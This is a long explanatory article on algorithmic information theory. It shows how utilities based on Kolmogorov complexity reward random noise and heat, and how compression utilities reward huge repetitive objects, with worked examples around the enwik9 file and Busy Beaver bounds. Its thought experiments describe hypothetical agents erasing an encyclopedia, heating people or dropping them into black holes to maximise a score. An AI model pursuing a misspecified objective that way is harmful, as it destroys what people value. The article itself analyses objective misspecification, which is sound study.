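# Why utilities built on Kolmogorov complexity are maximised by noise or by trivial patterns

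## What do Kolmogorov complexity and compression measure, and how can they serve as goals?

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that prints a full description of the object and then stops. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s. It became central to algorithmic information theory, which studies how much information a single object holds (Claude Shannon's older theory deals with how much a random source produces on average). A string of symbols with a simple pattern has low complexity however long it is, while a string with no pattern has a complexity about equal to its length.

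Some people have proposed that an intelligent agent should value complexity, since a world of organisms, cities and ideas seems better than a bare one and takes longer to describe. Others have proposed that it should value compressible data, since compressing data means finding the order in it. Both proposals can be written as formulas using Kolmogorov complexity, but the highest scores then go to things the proponents did not have in mind, random noise under the first and enormous objects with trivial patterns under the second.

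### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string of bits x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal computer print x and halt. A universal computer is one that, given suitable instructions, can run any program that any other computer can run. The length of x itself is written |x|. Running time doesn't affect K(x), so the shortest program counts even if it takes a million years to finish.

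One program that prints x simply quotes it: an instruction to print, followed by x itself. As the online notebook *Algorithmic Information Theory* (2015) points out, K(x) therefore can't be much bigger than |x|. In symbols,

K(x) ≤ |x| + c,

where c is the length of the print instruction and is the same for every x. How far K(x) falls below this ceiling depends on the string. Take three strings of a billion bits each.

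The first string is a billion zeros. A program can produce it with a loop that prints "0" n times. The loop has a fixed length, and writing down n, one billion, takes about 30 bits (the base-2 logarithm of a billion is 29.9). So K is about 30 bits plus a small constant, and doubling the string's length would add one bit.

The first billion binary digits of pi, by contrast, show no pattern to a reader who doesn't recognise them, and digits of pi do well on the usual statistical tests for randomness. But a short routine computes them, and the program again needs only that routine and 30 bits to specify where to stop, so K is perhaps a few thousand bits. K is small whenever a short rule generates the string, even if the rule isn't visible in the output.

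For the third string, toss a fair coin a billion times and write down the results. Almost every sequence obtained in this way has no program appreciably shorter than itself. The early tosses give no help with the later ones, so a program that prints the record has to carry the record inside it, and K(x) comes out at about |x|. Strings like this are called incompressible; "noise" is the everyday word. (The "almost" is needed because a fair coin can come up heads a billion times running.)

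Ordinary compression software shows the same contrast. In *Generating behavioral acts of predetermined apparent complexity*, Olifer (2017) ran gzip on files of 1,024 bytes. A file of zeros shrank to 35 bytes. Files of random bits grew to 1,053 bytes, because gzip could not shorten the data but still added its own bookkeeping. That overhead plays roughly the same role as c in the formula above.

K depends on the choice of computer, which looks like a serious defect in something that claims to measure a property of the string. The invariance theorem limits the damage. Suppose U and V are two universal computers. One way to print x on U is to load an emulator of V and then feed it V's shortest program for x. Hence

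K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + K_U(V),

where K_U(V) stands for the length of the emulator. The emulator is the same whatever x may be. Swapping U and V gives the matching inequality in the other direction, so the two measures differ by at most a constant that does not depend on the string.

The theorem puts no general limit on the size of that constant. Someone could build a contrived universal computer that prints the whole of *Hamlet* in response to a single bit, and on that computer *Hamlet* would have a complexity of one. But an emulator of this machine for an ordinary computer would have to contain the play, so the constant would be about as large as the shortest ordinary program for *Hamlet*. The choice of computer can therefore affect the measured complexity of a short string more than the string itself does, though it hardly matters for long strings with any reasonable pair of computers.

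When K serves as a goal, it is used to rank strings, and the theorem does not guarantee the same ranking on every computer. The gap between K_U and K_V can vary from string to string, so a change of computer can reverse the order of two strings whose complexities are close. If c is the largest possible gap, the change cannot reverse the order of two strings whose complexities differ by more than 2c. With a generous allowance of one megabyte for the emulator, 2c is 16 million bits, or 0.2 per cent of the capacity of a one-gigabyte drive.

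Textbooks also define K in different ways. Some require every program to mark its own end, for example. The versions differ by terms that grow like the logarithm of |x|, which is about 33 for a gigabyte (eight billion bits). We can safely ignore both additive constants and logarithmic terms unless a result depends on them.

### Two utility functions

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome. An agent that has one chooses the action whose outcome gets the highest number, or the highest number on average if the agent is unsure what its actions will bring about. A maximiser of the function is an available outcome such that no other available outcome gets a higher number. The same function can therefore have different maximisers for an agent with one disk and for an agent with a warehouse of them. If every available outcome can be improved on, the function has no maximiser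 and the agent has no best choice.

To use K in a utility function, one needs a string x that describes the outcome. The contents of a disk are already a string. For a room or a planet, someone has to decide what to record and how precisely, and the invariance theorem does not settle that choice. A description that gives every particle's position to ten decimal places is a different string from one that gives it to three, with a different length and a different K.

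The complexity utility is K(x) itself. It is appealing because much of what people would be sorry to lose, such as languages, ecosystems or a lifetime of memories, is intricate and could not be recreated from a short description. A living cell takes far longer to describe than a salt crystal of the same size, and a brain far longer than a lump of fat. Most people would not want to exchange our universe for one of identical grains, and K gives that universe a very low score. Olifer's work follows a similar intuition, starting from the observation that complex tasks go with complex behaviour. His measure uses K to grade the readings of an agent's sensors and motors, but subtracts an allowance for variation that makes no difference to the task.

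The compression utility is |x| − K(x), the number of bits that the best possible compression saves. It draws on the old idea that someone who understands how a thing works can describe it more briefly. For example, a table of planetary positions fills a book, but the laws of motion and a few starting values fit on a page and reproduce the table. Legg and Hutter (2007) similarly argue in *Universal Intelligence* that in Raven's progressive matrices, an intelligence test in which people continue a sequence of shapes, the simplest pattern that explains the shapes so far correctly predicts the next one.

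For text, the link between prediction and compression is exact. Tommy He (2026) explains in *tufazip* that if a model gives probability p to the word (or fragment of a word) that comes next, an ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for it. A word given a probability of 1 in 2 takes one bit, and a word given 1 in 1,024 takes ten. Doubling the probability of what actually follows saves one bit. The compressed length of a text is the sum of these bits, so anything that improves the predictions shortens the file, including knowledge of spelling, grammar or which river runs through which town. Matt Mahoney (2006), in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, even argues that ideal compression of text would be equivalent to passing the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in written conversation.

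This is good evidence that skill at compressing accompanies understanding, but weaker evidence for the compression utility. In a compression test, the examiner holds the text fixed and the contestants look for a shorter program. The definition of the compression utility already assumes the shortest program, so the agent changes the text instead. The argument from prediction does not show whether an agent that seeks out highly compressible data will end up with anything worth understanding.

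The two utilities are closely related. One counts the bits that the shortest program needs and the other counts the bits that it saves, so for any string at all

K(x) + (|x| − K(x)) = |x|.

If the length is fixed, the sum of the two utilities is fixed too, so any increase in one is an equal decrease in the other. Two agents with these utilities would rank the possible contents of a fixed-size disk in opposite orders. Their interests diverge less if the length can vary. Adding a second gigabyte of new encyclopedia articles to the first raises both utilities, because the new articles contain facts that no program could derive from the old ones and plenty of predictable English.

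### A one-gigabyte drive

Suppose an agent controls a drive that holds exactly 8 billion bits (one gigabyte). It can rewrite any of them but cannot add capacity, and its utility depends only on the drive's final contents. There are finitely many possible contents, 2 to the power of 8 billion, so both utilities have a maximiser.

At the start the drive holds enwik9, which Matt Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* describes as the first 10⁹ bytes of the English Wikipedia's text dump of 3 March 2006, markup included. The file is a convenient starting point because people value its contents and programmers have spent years trying to compress it.

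Much of that effort has gone into the Hutter Prize, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter pays to anyone who beats the previous record for enwik9 by at least one per cent. In April 2026, the contest's site, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, listed the record as 110,793,128 bytes, about a ninth of the original size. Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set it in September 2024 with a program called fx2-cmix. Later submissions, such as *cmix-obias*, which builds on their work, may have beaten it since.

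The record is an upper bound on the complexity of the file. A compressed archive and its decompressor together form a program that prints enwik9 and halts. K is the length of the shortest such program, so it cannot exceed their combined size, up to a constant that depends on the choice of computer. The bound holds only if that size includes everything needed to unpack the archive. Without such a rule, a contestant could hide the encyclopedia in the decompressor and submit an empty archive, which is the *Hamlet* trick again. Mahoney's benchmark, which ranks compressors on the same file, also counts the decompressor.

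That rule affected Tommy He's compressor, tufazip, which predicts the text with a neural network that keeps learning as it works through the file. The package includes a small pre-trained network of 4.33 megabytes. According to Tom's Hardware's *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB*, a larger pre-trained network predicted the text better and cut the archive to 99.17 megabytes, but the network was so large that the total was larger than with no pre-training.

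Nothing marks 110.8 million bytes as the end of the road. The prize restricts memory and running time, and K restricts neither. Programs outside the contest have already done better, and each one tightens the bound:

| Program | Listed by | Total size in bytes | K(enwik9) is at most | The compression utility is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip 1.3.5 | Mahoney, March 2026 | 322,630,796 | 2.58 billion bits | 5.42 billion bits |
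| fx2-cmix | Hutter Prize, April 2026 | 110,793,128 | 0.89 billion bits | 7.11 billion bits |
| tufazip | Tommy He, October 2026 | 105,388,353 | 0.84 billion bits | 7.16 billion bits |
| cmix-neif 2.0 | Tom's Hardware, November 2026 | about 89,350,000 | 0.71 billion bits | 7.29 billion bits |

The last two columns come from converting bytes to bits, at eight bits per byte, and subtracting the total from eight billion. The file and its complexity are the same in every row, and only the known bound on that complexity changes.

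No one knows how much further the compressed size of enwik9 could fall, and no one can simply calculate the limit, because no algorithm computes K for every string. Shannon estimated in 1950 that written English carries about one bit of information per character, a figure that Mahoney quotes. At that rate a billion characters would need 125 million bytes, but the best programs already do better, at roughly 0.7 bits per character. Shannon's figure was a rough estimate for a different sort of text, and enwik9 contains a good deal of repetitive markup as well as prose, so the estimate is not a lower limit for this file.

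The prize record is precise enough to compare the drive's present contents with the alternatives. With enwik9 on the drive, an agent with the complexity utility scores at most about 0.89 billion bits, and one with the compression utility scores at least about 7.11 billion. Neither can score more than a negligible constant above eight billion.

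## Why does a reward for complexity favour random noise?

Almost every possible way of filling the drive has a Kolmogorov complexity within a few bits of the eight-billion-bit maximum, and the encyclopedia is one of the rare exceptions. This is because each program produces at most one output, and there are too few short programs to produce more than a small fraction of the possible contents.

### Too few short programs

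Take the strings of n bits. None has a K much above n, because a program can quote its output. To save more than s bits on a string, a program must have fewer than n − s bits. There is one program of length zero, there are two of length one, four of length two and so on, which makes at most

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−s−1) = 2^(n−s) − 1

programs. Each of them prints at most one string. The count is generous, as the *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) point out, because some of these programs never halt, some print strings of the wrong length and some duplicate each other's output. There are 2^n strings of n bits altogether, so the fraction on which any program saves more than s bits is less than

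2^(n−s) / 2^n = 1/2^s.

There are eight three-bit strings but only seven shorter programs (one of length zero, two of length one, four of length two), so at least one string has no program shorter than itself, whatever computer we choose. For longer strings, *New Applications of the Incompressibility Method* shows that at least half can be shortened by no more than one bit, and at least three quarters by no more than two. According to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), more than 99 per cent of strings can be shortened by no more than seven bits, and more than 99.9 per cent by no more than ten.

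A run of n fair coin tosses is equally likely to produce any of the 2^n strings, so these fractions are also probabilities. If s is 20, the probability that the resulting string can be compressed by more than 20 bits is less than one in 1,048,576, whatever its length. The string's complexity is therefore at least n − 20 bits with probability above 99.9999 per cent. The maximum is n bits plus the small constant for the print instruction.

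The average shortfall is smaller still. The chance of falling short by more than zero bits is less than 1, because at least one string doesn't fall short. The chance of falling short by more than one bit is less than 1/2, by more than two bits less than 1/4, and so on. The expected shortfall is the sum of these chances, which is less than 2. So n coin tosses have an expected K of more than n − 2, and no other plan can beat them by more than two bits plus the constant.

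Conversely, the n-bit string with the highest K must be incompressible, because at least one n-bit string has a K of n or more. It can't contain any pattern that a program could use to shorten it. Suppose that 51 per cent of the bits on a one-gigabyte drive were ones. A code that used this slight excess would save about 2.3 million bits, so the string's K would be well below the maximum. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* describes a general version of this result that Per Martin-Löf proved in 1965. He formally defined a statistical test for randomness and showed that incompressible strings pass all such tests.

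### Erasing the encyclopedia

The agent with the complexity utility tosses a coin eight billion times and writes the results over the Wikipedia text. Its expected score is above 7,999,999,998 bits. Leaving the text alone would score at most 0.89 billion bits, going by the Hutter Prize record, so the noise scores at least nine times as much.

The agent has no algorithm for computing the K of its new string, but it doesn't need one, because the counting argument shows before any coin is tossed that K will almost certainly be high. The same argument shows that fewer than one in 2^(7.1 billion) of the possible fillings have a K as low as the encyclopedia's, and 2^(7.1 billion) has more than two billion decimal digits.

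Hardly any readable text would remain. Read as ordinary text, a billion random bytes should contain "cat" about 60 times, but the odds of finding "encyclopedia" anywhere are roughly one in 10²⁰. Keeping even a few favourite articles would lower the file's complexity. The first tenth of the file takes up 800 million bits, and a program on the Hutter Prize site's older list reproduces it from about 122 million. If the agent kept that tenth readable and filled the rest with noise, the file's complexity would be at least 680 million bits lower than if it were all noise.

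The agent could, however, keep the whole encyclopedia and lose almost no reward by compressing it first. The shortest program for a string is itself incompressible, as Zurek (1989) notes in *Algorithmic randomness and physical entropy*. If a shorter program printed it, a computer could run that program and then run its output, so the original would not have been the shortest. The agent could therefore store the text as a compressed archive and fill the remaining space with random bits. It would lose only the bits that a better compressor could still remove from the archive, and with perfect compression that loss would be negligible.

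Although some of the highest-scoring strings contain an encyclopedia, the complexity utility gives the agent no reason to choose one of them. Noise in place of the compressed archive scores just as well, and a reader without the decompressor could not tell the two apart. In *Efficiency Theory*, Yampolskiy (2011) defines knowledge as efficiently represented specified information. He observes that information in its most efficient form is essentially a random string and concludes that "randomness is pure knowledge", which he finds highly counterintuitive. This conclusion leaves out his requirement that the information be specified. K measures only length, so it gives a perfectly compressed archive the same score as an equally long string of coin tosses that describes nothing.

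*Algorithmic Information Theory* rejects K as a measure of complexity because "it's maximal for totally random things!" The notebook adds that K would be a good measure of randomness if anyone could calculate it. On that view, the agent has correctly maximised its utility function, and the mistake was calling the quantity "complexity".

### Where the randomness comes from

The agent can't calculate its coin tosses, so it has to get them from an outside source. Suppose the agent's code and stored data take up one megabyte and it decides what to write without any outside input. The agent then amounts to an eight-million-bit program that prints the contents of the drive, so its score can't exceed about eight million, a thousandth of the ceiling. Running a pseudorandom generator wouldn't raise this limit. The generator's output looks like noise, but its K is at most about the number of bits needed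 to specify the generator's code, its seed and the output's length.

Looking outside helps only if the world has more to offer. Imagine a deterministic world in which time moves in steps, and suppose that the laws and the starting state together take d bits to write down. A program can contain those d bits and a number t, apply the laws t times, print the resulting state and halt. Hence

K(state at time t) ≤ d + log₂ t,

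apart from smaller terms. The log₂ t is there because the program has to know when to stop. A program without it could list every state that the world will ever pass through, and Zurek considers why this shorter program doesn't count. K requires a program that prints the one state in question and nothing else.

The logarithm keeps this limit low. About 8 × 10⁶⁰ Planck times have passed since the Big Bang (the Planck time, about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, is often taken as the shortest meaningful interval), and a number of that size takes 203 bits to write. Specifying the drive's location among all the Planck-sized volumes in the observable universe takes about 615 more. If our universe were deterministic with a d of a few thousand bits, no drive in its history could have a K of more than several thousand bits, plus the length of the instructions for reading the bits off the matter.

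That is true of both the encyclopedia and the coin tosses, because a simulation of the whole universe would reproduce the editors and the coin. The lengths of their descriptions would differ by hundreds or thousands of bits, instead of the gap between 0.89 billion and eight billion. The counting argument remains valid in such a world, but it no longer applies to the agent's coin, because the coin's results are not drawn from all possible strings with equal probability. The agent would still prefer the outcome with the longest description, but noise would have no special advantage.

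Zurek studies a toy world of this kind whose state is a single whole number. At each step, the law multiplies the number by one constant, adds another and keeps the remainder after division by a large number. We can apply this to the drive by treating its contents as one number of eight billion binary digits. The number starts at zero, and each step multiplies it by 5, adds 1 and discards any digits that no longer fit. With these constants, the drive passes through every possible state before repeating.

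At a billion steps a second, digits fill the drive in under four seconds and look irregular. K is then only about 32 bits plus the length of the rule, because a program needs only the rule and the number of steps. After ten billion years, K is about 88 bits plus the length of the rule. The drive would have to run for about 2^(4 billion) steps for K to reach four billion bits, half the maximum. Zurek finds that, in general, K reaches half its typical value only after about the square root of P steps.

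This limit does not hold if the laws are indeterministic. On the standard reading of quantum mechanics, the past does not determine whether a given atom will decay in the next second, so no program can compute the outcome from the laws and the starting state. A program that reproduces the later state must therefore contain a record of what happened, and every fair binary event adds one bit to that record. A quantum noise source delivering a billion bits a second would fill the drive in eight seconds. The electrical noise in an ordinary circuit could do the same even in a deterministic world, if the starting state had a very long description, such as the positions of a vast number of molecules to many decimal places. In that case d would be enormous, and the noise source would transfer a little of that complexity to the drive.

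In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, whether tossing a coin raises K(x) depends on whether the string x describes the whole universe or a single branch. The universe as a whole develops deterministically, and every possible sequence of tosses occurs in some branch. As Zurek remarks, a program that lists every member of a set is often shorter than the shortest program for just one of them. For example, a simple loop prints all the strings of eight billion bits, while a typical one of those strings takes eight billion bits to specify. Each toss therefore adds almost nothing to the K of the whole universe but a full bit to the K of the agent's own branch, so an agent that cares about its own branch will keep tossing.

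### Heat

If the complexity utility applies to a whole room instead of a drive, the drive's contents hardly matter. Zurek in effect shows this by connecting K to entropy, the quantity physicists use to measure disorder. He divides the space in a container of gas, and the range of possible momenta, into cells so small that hardly any holds two particles. He then writes the exact state of the gas, its microstate, as a string with a 1 for each occupied cell and a 0 for each empty one.

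If the particles sit on a regular lattice, as in a crystal, a short routine generates all their positions and K is low. In a typical gas, each particle needs its own coordinates. If there are W possible microstates, a program can single one out by its number in a list, which takes log₂ W bits, and by the counting argument few microstates have a description much shorter than that. Ludwig Boltzmann's formula for entropy is the natural logarithm of W multiplied by a physical constant, so K and entropy are the same quantity in different units. For N particles of mass m in a volume V at temperature T, the result in three dimensions is

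K ≈ N log₂(V / (N ΔV)) + (3/2) N log₂(mkT / Δp²),

where k is Boltzmann's constant, ΔV is the volume of a cell and Δp is its width in momentum. This is the Sackur–Tetrode equation, which physicists had obtained for the entropy of an ideal gas long before anyone defined K.

According to the formula, doubling the volume adds one bit per particle and doubling the temperature adds one and a half. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules. If we treat it as an ideal gas in a sealed container, warming it from 20 to 21 degrees Celsius adds about 1.8 × 10²⁰ bits, as much as filling 23 billion one-gigabyte drives with random bits. An agent with this utility would therefore heat the air rather than write random bits to a drive.

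An agent rewarded for complexity could tell that it was raising a gas's Kolmogorov complexity, K, without tracking any molecules. Zurek proves that the average K over all the microstates a gas might be in is at least the gas's statistical entropy, and exceeds it by no more than the length of a description of the possible microstates and their probabilities. That description is short for a gas at a known temperature, volume and pressure, so the agent needs only a thermometer and a pressure gauge.

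The same arithmetic applies to people. A human body has about 7 × 10²⁷ atoms, so once it was hot enough to be a gas, each further doubling of the temperature would add about 10²⁸ bits. If a brain has a quadrillion connections between its neurons and each takes a thousand bits to describe, a complete record of them would take 10¹⁸ bits, one ten-billionth of what each doubling adds. An agent that valued a person for their Kolmogorov complexity would do best to heat them to the highest temperature it could reach.

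Or it might drop them into a black hole. By the usual formula for black-hole entropy, a 70-kilogram person who fell into a hole with the mass of the Sun would raise its entropy by about 10⁴⁹ bits. (Treating this as an increase in K assumes that a black hole's entropy counts its microstates, as most physicists think it does.) Squeezing the person into a separate black hole would be a poor choice, because a 70-kilogram hole has an entropy of only about 2 × 10²⁰ bits, far less than the body's.

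If the agent has a fixed amount of energy in a fixed volume, then, ignoring gravity, K is highest at thermal equilibrium, so the agent would burn everything flammable and let the products mix. If it has unlimited energy, no choice would be best, because the formula for K keeps rising with T.

The case for heat, like the one for coin tosses, depends on a source of randomness. The K of a gas matches its entropy only if the microstate is typical. In a deterministic world with a short description, the d + log₂ t limit applies to hot gas too, and log₂ t would stay far below 10²² bits for any realistic time. A physicist would measure a high entropy, but the gas's K would be low. Zurek points out that his toy world approaches equilibrium far too slowly to model a real gas well.

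### The choice of description

Heat scores highest only if the description of the room includes the motion of individual molecules, and the score depends on how precisely it does so. If we halve the width of the cells in every direction, for momentum as well as position, K goes up by six bits per particle although the gas hasn't changed. K would grow without limit as the description became finer if quantum mechanics did not set a smallest cell. Zurek also suggests comparing states only at the same resolution, so that the cell sizes cancel. Warming the air by one degree then adds the same number of bits with large cells as with small ones, as long as the description still tracks every molecule.

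A much coarser description changes which state has the highest K. Suppose the string x records a room three metres long, wide and high as a billion cubes with three-millimetre sides, and gives each cube one of 256 colours. That takes one byte per cube, or one gigabyte in all. Hot air fills the room evenly, so a short program can describe it as one colour repeated a billion times, and its K is close to the minimum. The counting argument for the drive now applies to the cubes, so the agent would pack the room with coloured grains and shuffle them thoroughly to give each cube a random colour.

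One could also rule out most strings and let the agent choose only among the rest. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) states that if a program can list a set of at most 2^m strings, each of them has a K of at most m plus a constant. The count of short programs also shows that, if the set has exactly 2^m members, a member drawn at random has a K of at least m − 20 with probability above 99.9999 per cent. For example, if the drive may contain only words from a dictionary of 65,536 entries, each word is worth up to 16 bits, and the agent gets nearly all of those bits by picking words at random.

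Even the shape of the cells can affect K, since a contrived grid can make a disorderly gas look regular. Zurek counts the description of the grid as part of the program, so a complicated grid adds to the program's length the bits needed to specify it. This stops a contrived grid from lowering K unfairly, but it leaves open which features of the world the string should record. A designer who wanted to protect people could record only their thoughts and memories, and the agent would then do best to make those random.

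## Why does a reward for compressed data favour huge repetitive objects?

The two utilities add up to the same total for every string that fills a drive of fixed size. The compression utility |x| − K(x) is therefore highest for the strings with the shortest programs, where the complexity utility is lowest. Random noise, which scores near the maximum on the complexity utility, has a compression utility of about zero. A drive full of zeros comes within a small constant of the best possible score, and the digits of pi come within a few thousand bits of it.

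### The shortest programs

To print n zeros takes a one-line loop, whose length *Lower Bounds on the van der Waerden Numbers* (2010) gives as log₂ n plus a constant. For the eight billion bits of the drive, log₂ n is about 33. No other contents can beat the zeros by more than a small constant. Take the shortest program for any n-bit string x and add an instruction that replaces every bit of the output with a zero. The new program prints n zeros, so

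K(n zeros) ≤ K(x) + c,

where c is the length of the added instruction and is the same for every x.

The digits of pi score lower than the zeros only by the extra length of the routine that computes them, which is less than a millionth of the total.

A designer might rule out drives full of zeros by rejecting any string in which the same 1,000-bit block occurs twice, but the digits of pi would almost certainly still pass. If the designer then bans pi specifically, the agent can use the digits of the square root of 2 or the output of a pseudorandom generator.

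More elaborate rules fail too, unless they are extremely long. Let the rule be any program that reads an n-bit string and answers yes or no, and let f be the rule's length in bits. If the rule accepts any n-bit string at all, a short program can print one: it goes through the strings in numerical order, applies the rule to each and prints the first that passes. The search might outlast the Sun, but K ignores running time. So some permitted string scores at least

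n − f − log₂ n − c.

A rule with 30 kilobytes of code has an f of 240,000 bits and lowers the best available score by about 0.003 per cent. To make the encyclopedia the best permitted choice, the rule would have to be about as long as the encyclopedia's own shortest program.

### Randomness deficiency

Algorithmic information theory has long had a use for |x| − K(x), as a measure of how badly a string fits the hypothesis that a fair coin produced it. The theory's name for it is randomness deficiency. Vereshchagin and Shen (2016), in *Algorithmic statistics*, credit the original suggestion to Kolmogorov and give a more general definition. For a string x and a probability distribution P that might have produced it, the deficiency is

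d(x|P) = −log₂ P(x) − K(x|P),

where K(x|P) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when it gets P as free input. With n fair coin tosses, every string has probability 2^(−n), so the first term is n. Supplying P then amounts to supplying n, and the formula becomes n − K(x|n). This differs from |x| − K(x) only by a term of the order of the deficiency's own logarithm.

The counting argument for noise also works as a statistical test, because the chance that coin tosses give a deficiency above c is at most 2^(−c). A drive with exactly four billion ones and four billion zeros is slightly too regular for a fair coin. Its deficiency is about 17 bits, consistent with the order of log n that *Randomness* gives for balanced strings. The encyclopedia's deficiency is at least 7.11 billion bits, and that of a drive of all zeros is almost eight billion. An agent that maximises the compression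 utility therefore seeks the outcome that is hardest to attribute to a fair coin.

Data can differ from coin tosses in many ways, most of which have nothing to do with knowledge. Vereshchagin and Shen give the example of an incompressible string followed by an equal number of zeros. If such a string fills the one-gigabyte drive, its compression utility is about four billion bits. Relative to a process that tosses a coin for the first half and then writes zeros, however, its deficiency is close to zero. The compression utility is always measured relative to coin tosses that fill the whole drive, so leaving half of it blank adds four billion bits.

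### A second drive

The Hutter Prize record compresses the Wikipedia text by about 89 per cent, so the agent starts with a reward of at least 7.11 billion bits. A drive full of zeros would earn it eight billion bits, less a few dozen, so the agent erases the text.

An agent that replaces enwik9 with zeros gains K(enwik9) minus the small K of the zeros, which is nearly all the information in the text. This gain is at most 0.89 billion bits and raises the reward by no more than 12.5 per cent. The predictable parts of the text, such as its grammar and repeated markup, already earned nearly the full reward. The gain comes from removing the names, dates and choices of wording that no program could derive.

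The smallest award in the Hutter Prize for text compression, 5,000 euros, requires a saving of about 1.1 megabytes, or 8.9 million bits, on the current record. A better compressor would not raise the agent's score, because the score depends on K itself and the compressor would only improve people's estimate of K. The agent could gain 8.9 million bits by overwriting about ten megabytes of typical text with zeros.

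Adding a second drive increases the reward far more than any change to the first. If the second drive holds zeros, it adds eight billion bits to |x| and about one bit to K, because the loop only has to count twice as far. The agent gains at least nine times as much as it did by erasing the encyclopedia. In the table, the loop that prints zeros is assumed to take 100 bits plus the logarithm of the number of zeros.

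| Contents | Length in bits | K | Difference, length − K | Ratio, length / K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia | 8 billion | at most 0.89 billion | at least 7.11 billion | at least 9 |
| One drive of zeros | 8 billion | about 133 | 8.00 billion | 60 million |
| Encyclopedia and one drive of zeros | 16 billion | at most 0.89 billion | at least 15.11 billion | at least 18 |
| Two drives of zeros | 16 billion | about 134 | 16.00 billion | 119 million |
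| A thousand drives of zeros | 8,000 billion | about 143 | 8,000 billion | 56 billion |

A second copy of the encyclopedia would add as much utility as a blank drive, because a program can print the same text twice. A gigabyte of new articles, or of any other new information, would add less than either because it would increase K.

In a physical room, the agent does the reverse of heating the air. In Zurek's cell-by-cell description, freezing a gas into a perfect crystal shortens its program, and pumping all the gas out leaves only zeros. As with the drives, size matters more than contents, so the agent would do best to enclose as much empty space as it could. If it also controls the grid, it can raise its reward without changing the room, because halving the cell width in every position and momentum direction makes the string 64 times as long.

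### No largest score

If the agent can always add another drive, no string maximises the compression utility. A string of n zeros scores n − log₂ n − c, which grows without limit, so for any string, some longer run of zeros scores higher. The agent therefore has no best time to stop, and if it never stops, there are no final contents to score.

Rewarding the ratio |x|/K(x) instead of the difference |x| − K(x) still favours huge repetitive objects. For a string of n zeros, the ratio is n/(log₂ n + c), which nearly doubles whenever n doubles. On a drive of fixed size, the ratio ranks strings in the same order as the difference, because both fall as K(x) rises.

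The ratio does change how much the agent gains by destroying the encyclopedia. Under the difference, it gains at most 0.89 billion bits however many drives it owns, which with a million drives is about one part in nine million of its score. Under the ratio, K is the divisor for the entire collection. If K is as high as the prize record allows, erasing the text multiplies the score by more than six million with one drive and by more than five million with a million drives.

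If erasing the encyclopedia carried a one-in-a-million risk of losing the contents of all million drives, the agent whose utility is the difference would expect to lose eight billion bits and gain at most 0.89 billion, so it would keep the encyclopedia. The agent whose utility is the ratio would erase it.

### A limit on the program instead

A designer could cap the length of the program but not the length of the string, allowing any string x with K(x) ≤ k. Compression utility then has a maximum, because there are finitely many programs of at most k bits and so finitely many allowed strings. If the longest of these strings has length B(k), the maximum utility lies between B(k) − k and B(k).

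B is a version of the Busy Beaver function, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. He asked how many marks a Turing machine (a simple abstract computer) with a given number of internal states could leave on its tape before halting. *Kolmogorov Complexity Theory over the Reals* (2008) defines the function by program length and longest output string, as here. Andreev (2017), in *Busy beavers and Kolmogorov complexity*, defines it as the largest number whose complexity is at most k, which is equivalent up to a constant change in k.

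B eventually outgrows every function that a program can compute. Let f be such a function, as steep as you like. Write a program that contains the number k, computes f(k) + 1 and prints that many zeros. It needs about log₂ k bits for k and a fixed number for everything else. Once k is large enough, this total is less than k, so the program fits under the cap and

B(k) ≥ f(k) + 1.

From that point on, B stays ahead. *Bounds on the rates of growth and convergence of all physical processes* (2024) points out that, by Radó's theorem, no computable function can even trade the lead with the Busy Beaver forever.

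The longest possible output grows enormously even among very short programs. BusyBeaverWiki's *Lambda Calculus* lists record outputs for a minimal programming language. The longest output is 20 bits for programs of 20 bits, and 160 bits for programs of 30 bits. At 34 bits it is 327,686 bits, or about 41 kilobytes. At 35 bits it is 3.8 × 10¹³, enough to fill more than 4,700 one-gigabyte drives, and at 36 bits it is 5.8 × 10⁷⁷. A program of 38 bits prints more than 10^19,729 bits, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is about 10⁸⁰.

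The outputs at 34, 35, 36 and 38 bits are repetitive because each is a number in Church's notation, which *The Largest Number Representable in 64 Bits* (Tromp, 2026) represents as the five-bit pattern 01110 repeated once for each unit, with a few bits at either end. The 34-bit program produces 65,536 repetitions and the 35-bit program produces 7.6 trillion.

Additive constants, which could be ignored until now, matter a great deal here. Changing the universal computer shifts k by a constant, and Andreev shows that requiring programs to mark their own ends shifts it by at most slightly more than log₂ k. But increasing k by one bit, from 35 to 36, multiplies the record output by more than 10⁶⁴. Tromp's preprint describes a 49-bit program in Church's language whose output exceeds Graham's number, which has too many digits to fit in the observable universe. The smallest Turing machine known to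 exceed Graham's number takes 168 bits to encode.

No algorithm can find the best permitted string for every k. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (2016) explains why using a closely related function, which gives the longest running time of any halting machine of a given size. If an algorithm could compute this function, we could tell whether any machine halts by running it for that many steps, because a machine still running after that would never halt. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for all programs. An agent with a real warehouse doesn't need the best string, because a very short loop already fills all the space it has.

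A cap on K also applies to an agent that gets no outside input. With the compression utility and unlimited storage, the one-megabyte agent from the previous section could in principle score about B(8 million).

### Infinite expectations

So far the agent has known what its actions would bring about. If it doesn't, it has to average the scores over its hypotheses, and the growth of B can make that average infinite. de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*, studies an agent that exchanges actions and perceptions with an unknown environment, one step at a time. He makes three assumptions:

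- The agent gives every computable environment a probability above zero, and an algorithm can compute a positive lower bound on each of these probabilities.
- Its utility depends only on the sequence of its perceptions.
- The utility is "computably unbounded from above". For some finite beginnings of a perception sequence, an algorithm can give a score that every continuation is sure to reach, and these guaranteed scores have no upper limit.

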